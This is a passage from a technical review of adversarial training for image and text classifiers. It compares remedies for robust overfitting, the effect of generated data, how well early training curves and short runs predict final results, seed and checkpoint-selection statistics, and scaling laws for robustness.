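Weight averaging alone improved the best checkpoint by 2.4 points but did not stop robustness from declining. As the current weights get worse, their average eventually does too. The FastAT Benchmark's much larger gain from weight averaging was measured at the best checkpoints, so it does not show that averaging prevents the decline during long training.

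The next two methods in the table smooth the training targets. Distillation trains a network to match another network's predicted probabilities, which are usually less certain than the labels. Dong's method uses a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. Both reduced the decline to about one point or less, as expected if unsuitable labels cause the decline. Distillation did so with almost no loss of clean accuracy, although it was combined with weight averaging.

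Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images:

min over w of max over v of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + δ, y) ]

Here w is the network's weights and v is a small change to them that raises the loss. Training therefore favours weights whose robust loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The method almost eliminated the decline in robustness, but final clean accuracy was four points lower than with plain PGD training. Xu and Zhang suggest that the method penalises curvature too heavily, including in directions that help the network fit robust features.

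Wang, Li and colleagues developed ReBAT, which penalises differences between the predictions of the current and weight-averaged networks and cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor. A smaller cut had made the best epoch worse in Rice's experiments, which used the current weights for evaluation. With weight averaging, they found that halving the rate gave a better best epoch than dividing it by ten, and only a slight decline afterwards. Averaging reduces random fluctuations, as a larger cut would, but without making the training images as easy to memorise.

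They also raised the attack budget used in training after the learning-rate cut, to restore the balance between attacker and trainer. A budget of 12/255 reduced the decline and took the averaged network's accuracy under PGD-20 above 57%, but 16/255 harmed robustness. ReBAT also benefited from longer training when they combined it with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.1 points from the same extra training.

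The ranking of remedies can change with the dataset. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) compares three remedies on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. One of them, trajectory reweighting, saves the changes in the weights over several stretches of training, then combines them in the proportions that give the lowest robust loss on held-out images.

| Dataset | Early stopping | Weight averaging | Trajectory reweighting |
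|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 45.7% | 40.2% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7% | 23.9% | 25.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14.4% | 17.9% | 18.8% |

On SVHN, weight averaging was 5.5 points worse than early stopping. Trajectory reweighting did best on all four datasets, but it fits its proportions to the held-out images, so a fair estimate of its robustness needs a separate test set.

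Lee and colleagues smoothed the labels of only the hardest images, lowering the target for the correct class to about 0.9. Robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell less than when they removed those images. Smoothing the labels of easy images reduced robustness. They found it hard to determine the best number of images to smooth, so they proposed smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

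### Extra and generated data

More data should help if the network overfits because it has too few examples. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can supply millions of extra labelled images.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured how the decline depends on the amount of generated data. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. Each epoch still used 50,000 images. In the smaller experiments, about 15,000 of these were original and 35,000 were generated. The second column, calculated from these numbers, shows how often training used each generated image.

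| Generated images | Times each one appeared | PGD-40 accuracy, best epoch | PGD-40 accuracy, last epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% | 46.5% | −9.2 points |
| 50,000 | 280 | 57.0% | 50.0% | −6.9 points |
| 100,000 | 140 | 59.9% | 55.0% | −4.9 points |
| 200,000 | 70 | 61.7% | 60.3% | −1.4 points |
| 500,000 | 28 | 63.9% | 63.7% | −0.2 points |
| 1 million | 14 | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 points |
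| 50 million | Less than once | 65.4% | 65.2% | −0.1 points |

The decline almost disappeared with 500,000 generated images, ten times the size of the original training set. The small remaining gaps may be noise, because the highest score in a noisy series is usually a little above the last one. All these runs used weight averaging and mild label smoothing, but those two measures were not enough to prevent a 9-point decline in the run without generated images.

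Longer training also became useful with generated images. With 20 million of them, last-epoch accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.8% in a 400-epoch run and 67.3% in a 2,400-epoch run. In the longest run, accuracy at the last epoch was within 0.01 points of the best. Without generated images, accuracy in a 400-epoch run fell from 54.6% at epoch 86 to 44.9% at the end.

In the 2,400-epoch run, a fifth of each batch came from the original dataset, so the network trained on each original image about 480 times, compared with 400 times in the 400-epoch run without generated data. Repeating the original images hundreds of times is therefore not enough to make robustness decline if the network also has to fit many other images. Training accuracy fell as the amount of generated data grew, which suggests that the network had less opportunity to memorise individual examples.

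The images have to be good enough to help. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% with one million images made in five sampling steps, compared with 63.4% for images made in 20 steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues measured the gap between the best and last epochs only for their smaller architecture. Larger networks may need more than 500,000 images, because they can memorise more.

In the limiting case, the dataset is so large that training never repeats an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) does this with generated CIFAR-10 images. The network then cannot benefit from memorising a particular image. Its robust accuracy on real photographs could still decline if it adapted to peculiarities of the generated ones, so real held-out images remain necessary.

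Current training methods still use generated data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that combining generated images with a second technique, aligning a classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model, improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But higher robustness in a finished model does not show whether its accuracy fell from an earlier peak. The 2023 comparison of best and last epochs is more direct evidence that large generated datasets can remove the decline, but it covers only one architecture on CIFAR-10.

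## How well early curves and single runs predict the final model

Adversarial training takes so much computation that researchers often judge a method by its first epochs, a smaller model or a single run. These shortcuts sometimes work, but a run that leads early can finish well behind.

### Early leaders that finish behind

Pang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. With weaker decay, the network learned faster in the first few epochs, but its robustness began to decline sooner. The table gives the results at each run's best checkpoint.

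| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the network trained with the strongest weight decay improved most slowly at first but finished with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, by 7 points. The strongest weight decay still gave the most robust network when they cut the learning rate early, before the networks began to overfit.

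Early comparisons can also mislead when runs use different learning-rate schedules. Robust accuracy usually jumps when the learning rate is cut, so at epoch 60, a run with a cut at epoch 50 may look better than a run with a cut at epoch 100, even if it ends up worse. A short run that completes its own schedule is therefore a better guide to the final result than the first part of a long run.

Some early leads last. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) follows text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters through repeated rounds of adversarial training. The training attack adds a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the text. Larger models that started more robust stayed ahead, but their lead did not grow.

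Which model leads can also depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training rounds or the computation and time used. The larger classifiers needed fewer rounds but more computation than the smaller ones to reach the same robustness. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) reports a similar contrast for a method that trains only a short prefix for a language model. Adversarial training reached a given clean accuracy in fewer epochs than ordinary training, but 20 of its epochs took as long as 100 epochs of ordinary training.

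### Short runs and weak attacks as previews

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested whether training runs that use little compute can help choose settings for full runs. They trained 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, for 1 to 16 epochs and with 1 to 20 attack steps. They then compared tuning methods that explore with low-compute runs against methods that use only full runs.

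On SVHN, the method that used both short runs and weak attacks found an equally good configuration 5.4 times as fast as a standard method that used only full runs. On ImageNet, it was 2.45 times as fast. Short runs are therefore useful for predicting the results of longer ones. But a full run lasted only 16 epochs, so the experiment cannot show whether the configurations that lead early in a 200-epoch run still lead after the late decline.

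In some settings, the results of training with a weak attack predicted those of training with a stronger one well. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the errors after training with FGSM or with fewer PGD steps correlated above 95% with those after PGD-20 training. On the smaller datasets, the correlation for FGSM was lower, especially at larger budgets, and fell as far as 53%. Mendes and colleagues link this to the weaknesses of FGSM training, including catastrophic overfitting.

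Another shortcut is to train candidate architectures without an attack. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 small architectures on three image datasets, with three seeds each. They compared the resulting CIFAR-10 rankings with published results for the same architectures after ordinary training.

| Measured after ordinary training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
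|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.38 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.97 |

Ordinary networks have so little robustness to PGD that the differences between them are probably weak evidence about the architecture. Clean accuracy is a much better guide here, though it is a poor guide to when a single run loses its robustness. But the 0.97 figure covers architectures from very poor to very good, and Wu and colleagues found that clean and robust rankings agreed less well near the top. Robust rankings were also similar across the three datasets, but all three use images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller.

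### Early robustness in ordinary training

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied robustness to natural corruptions such as noise and blur, rather than to adversarial attacks. They trained their networks without an attack. In the layers nearest the image, the features of clean and corrupted images were most similar early in training and became less similar later. In deeper layers, the similarity did not decline steadily.

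Freezing the early layers partway through training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy rose to 43.1% when those layers were returned to an earlier state and then trained slowly. These results show that training the early layers for longer can do harm, but they are weaker evidence that robustness emerges during the early epochs. In a test with ResNet-18, freezing helped at every point from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and slightly more at the earlier points. If epoch 0 means the random initial weights, freezing helped even before the layers had learned anything.

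Yang and colleagues measured features in a few layers, under changes not optimised by an attacker, so their study does not show that accuracy under PGD peaks early. They mention robust overfitting as a reason to look for a similar pattern.

### Small settings that reverse comparisons

Pang and colleagues listed the published settings of 21 adversarial training methods. Weight decay varied from 0.0001 to 0.0005, batch size from 32 to 256 and training length from 30 to 300 epochs. They found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ by about 5 percentage points between the settings in the TRADES code and those of Rice and colleagues. These settings differ in weight decay, in the starting noise for PGD and in how batch normalisation works during the attack.

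Weight decay accounts for most of the gap. With learning rate η and decay λ, each update is

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · gradient

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 alone would shrink the weights by about 2% per epoch, compared with 0.4% for a decay of 0.0001. Plots of the decision boundary showed wider margins around images when the model was trained with the stronger decay. A wider margin protects an image from small perturbations but changes few predictions on clean images, which is consistent with the nearly constant clean accuracy in the earlier table.

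In training mode, batch normalisation rescales signals using the current batch and updates the stored averages that the network will use at test time. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages without updating them. If the network is in training mode during the PGD-10 attack, the stored averages also include the images from every intermediate attack step, which differ from the finished adversarial examples. Across six architectures, switching to evaluation mode during the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed PGD-10 accuracy by less than 0.6 points in either direction.

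Rice and colleagues start PGD from a uniformly random point within the perturbation budget, while TRADES starts it from the clean image plus Gaussian noise. The starting point can matter if the attack tends to get stuck near the clean image. But weight decay alone changed PGD-10 accuracy by 4.5 points, so the other two settings probably contributed little to the 5-point gap.

A difference this large can reverse a comparison between methods. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the same architecture, with the attack in training mode throughout.

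| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES is ahead in both rows. But PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005, the value Rice and colleagues used, beats TRADES with 0.0002, the value in the TRADES code. The strong result for early-stopped PGD training therefore came partly from its weight decay.

Settings also interact. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut PGD-10 accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%, but also quadrupling the learning rate raised it to 55.5%. A method that works best with large batches could look poor only because the learning rate was not raised to match.

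Even a careful copy of a published recipe can score lower than the original. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reimplemented one from its description and released code. Their network reached 59.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the published 63.6%, and they could not find the cause.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

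Reporting accuracy from the epoch with the highest test accuracy overstates a method's robustness, because the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by luck. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 10,000 images. The sampling error of each score is about 0.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best score would average 51.1%.

Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same test images wrong, so choosing the best one on those images introduces less bias than it would if their errors were independent. The 0.2-point difference in Rice's CIFAR-10 experiment suggests this. The bias matters more when a researcher also tries many settings on the same test images.

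Debenedetti and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy under PGD-40 on some of the test images, then reported AutoAttack results. Choosing with a different attack reduces the risk of favouring networks that happen to resist AutoAttack, but the choice is still biased towards networks that happen to do well on those images.

A held-out split removes that bias if the researcher uses it to choose the epoch and every other setting, and attacks the test images only afterwards. The test images then don't influence the choice, so their sampling error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The chosen epoch's score on the held-out images is still inflated and should not serve as the final result. A split also doesn't correct for gradient masking, which can inflate the scores on both sets.

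### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on how much results vary between runs and how small a difference matters. If each method has n seeds and its results have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s · √(2/n)

The table shows how many seeds each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

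| Standard deviation between seeds | To detect 1 point | To detect 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 6 | 17 |
| 1.0 points | 17 | 64 |

Many stable methods in the FastAT Benchmark had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points. Three seeds, a common choice, are therefore enough to detect large differences between stable methods, but differences of half a point often need more.

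For methods that sometimes collapse, counting the failed runs is more informative than averaging across runs. But even ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Running more seeds does not reduce the error from using a limited number of test images. If two networks are tested on 10,000 images and exactly one of them is right on 10% of those images, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. More seeds also do not correct for poor settings, which affect every run of a badly tuned method.

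Repeating the largest runs is often impractical. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models but reported no confidence intervals, because one of their largest runs took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller runs, that predicts the result of a larger one. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 55.0% to 56.3%. The effect of weight decay alone is several times as large.

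*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* separates the effects of model size and data. It draws on 238 CIFAR-10 training runs, with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and mostly 5 to 100 million generated images. For generated images as good as real ones, the fitted loss is

6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is a TRADES objective, which mixes clean and robust performance. Across the fitted runs, it predicted robust accuracy closely through the straight line 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. Loss and accuracy can therefore agree well when the recipe stays the same. The formula gives the following predictions.

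| Parameters | Images | Loss | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 0.68 | 74% |
| 3.16 billion | 100 million | 0.66 | 76% |
| 316 million | 1 billion | 0.63 | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

The formula also predicted losses for two image generators that the fit had not used. In new training runs with its recommended settings, a network less than a third the size of the previous best model scored about a point higher under AutoAttack with the same computation. A larger run with 500 million images reached 73.7%, about three points above the previous best. This is good evidence for extrapolating to about five times as much data.

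The 90% ceiling is much less certain. Three ways of fitting the runs predicted losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times larger than the largest run. Using the same straight line to convert loss to accuracy gives about 88%, 80% and 79%.

A pure power law, which has no floor, gives the most optimistic prediction. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) helps explain why. It proves that a sum of power laws with positive coefficients curves upwards on log-log axes. A straight line fitted to small models therefore gives values that are too low for large ones. For example, the slope of 0.9N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.2 on these axes rises from 0.57 at N = 1 to 1.15 at N = 1,000. Canale applied this to the growing cost of making models safe, but the loss formula is also such a sum, with a constant as one of its terms.

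A small human study gives some independent support for a ceiling near 90%. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Some of the perturbed images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, so no classifier could be expected to recover their original labels reliably.

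*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also reports diminishing returns in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. The curves flattened with more epochs, and each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. A weak attack cannot explain this result, because certified accuracy is measured without an attack.

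Small runs also need their own tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that in ordinary language-model training, scaling laws appear only when the runs at each size are fully tuned. Weight decay can shift robust accuracy by 7 points, so adversarial training probably needs the same care. Incomplete tuning may also partly explain the low exponent of 0.01, because Debenedetti and colleagues could not match the best published result with the same recipe.

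### Evidence beyond small images

Studies of larger images and text support some of the patterns in training curves, though usually in less detail than the CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Pattern | Evidence beyond small image benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Flat or slow start | Vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and in fine-tuning; a ConvNeXt on full ImageNet |
| Masking in single-step training | ImageNet networks |
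| Catastrophic overfitting | One ImageNet run with a random start |
| Robust overfitting | ImageNet, with large fluctuations; pretrained language models |
| Weak training attacks as previews | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
| Smooth gains with scale | Text classifiers and text-retrieval models |

Other findings come from experiments on small images. These include the weight-decay reversal, the batch-by-batch record of catastrophic overfitting, the seed-dependent failures of TRADES and the near-disappearance of robust overfitting with generated data.

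For text models, size alone doesn't reliably predict adversarial robustness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, increasing a spam classifier without adversarial training from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made attacks more successful. The trends were much smoother with adversarial training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports the same contrast for models that search for relevant documents, whose adversarial robustness fitted a scaling law only after adversarial training.

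Canale reanalysed adversarial-training data for the Pythia family of text classifiers and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is model size. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much computation, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6 times.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This figure is an average that covers random perturbations, masks and natural corruptions, so it does not predict accuracy under PGD.

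The evidence on robust overfitting in text is mixed. *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023) found that robust test loss rose as training continued, and attributed this to the model memorising adversarial examples. But in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, extra rounds of training kept reducing attack success, which fell below 5% at every model size. Both results can be true, because loss can rise without the model making more errors. The second study also added 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool each round, which left less opportunity to memorise old ones.
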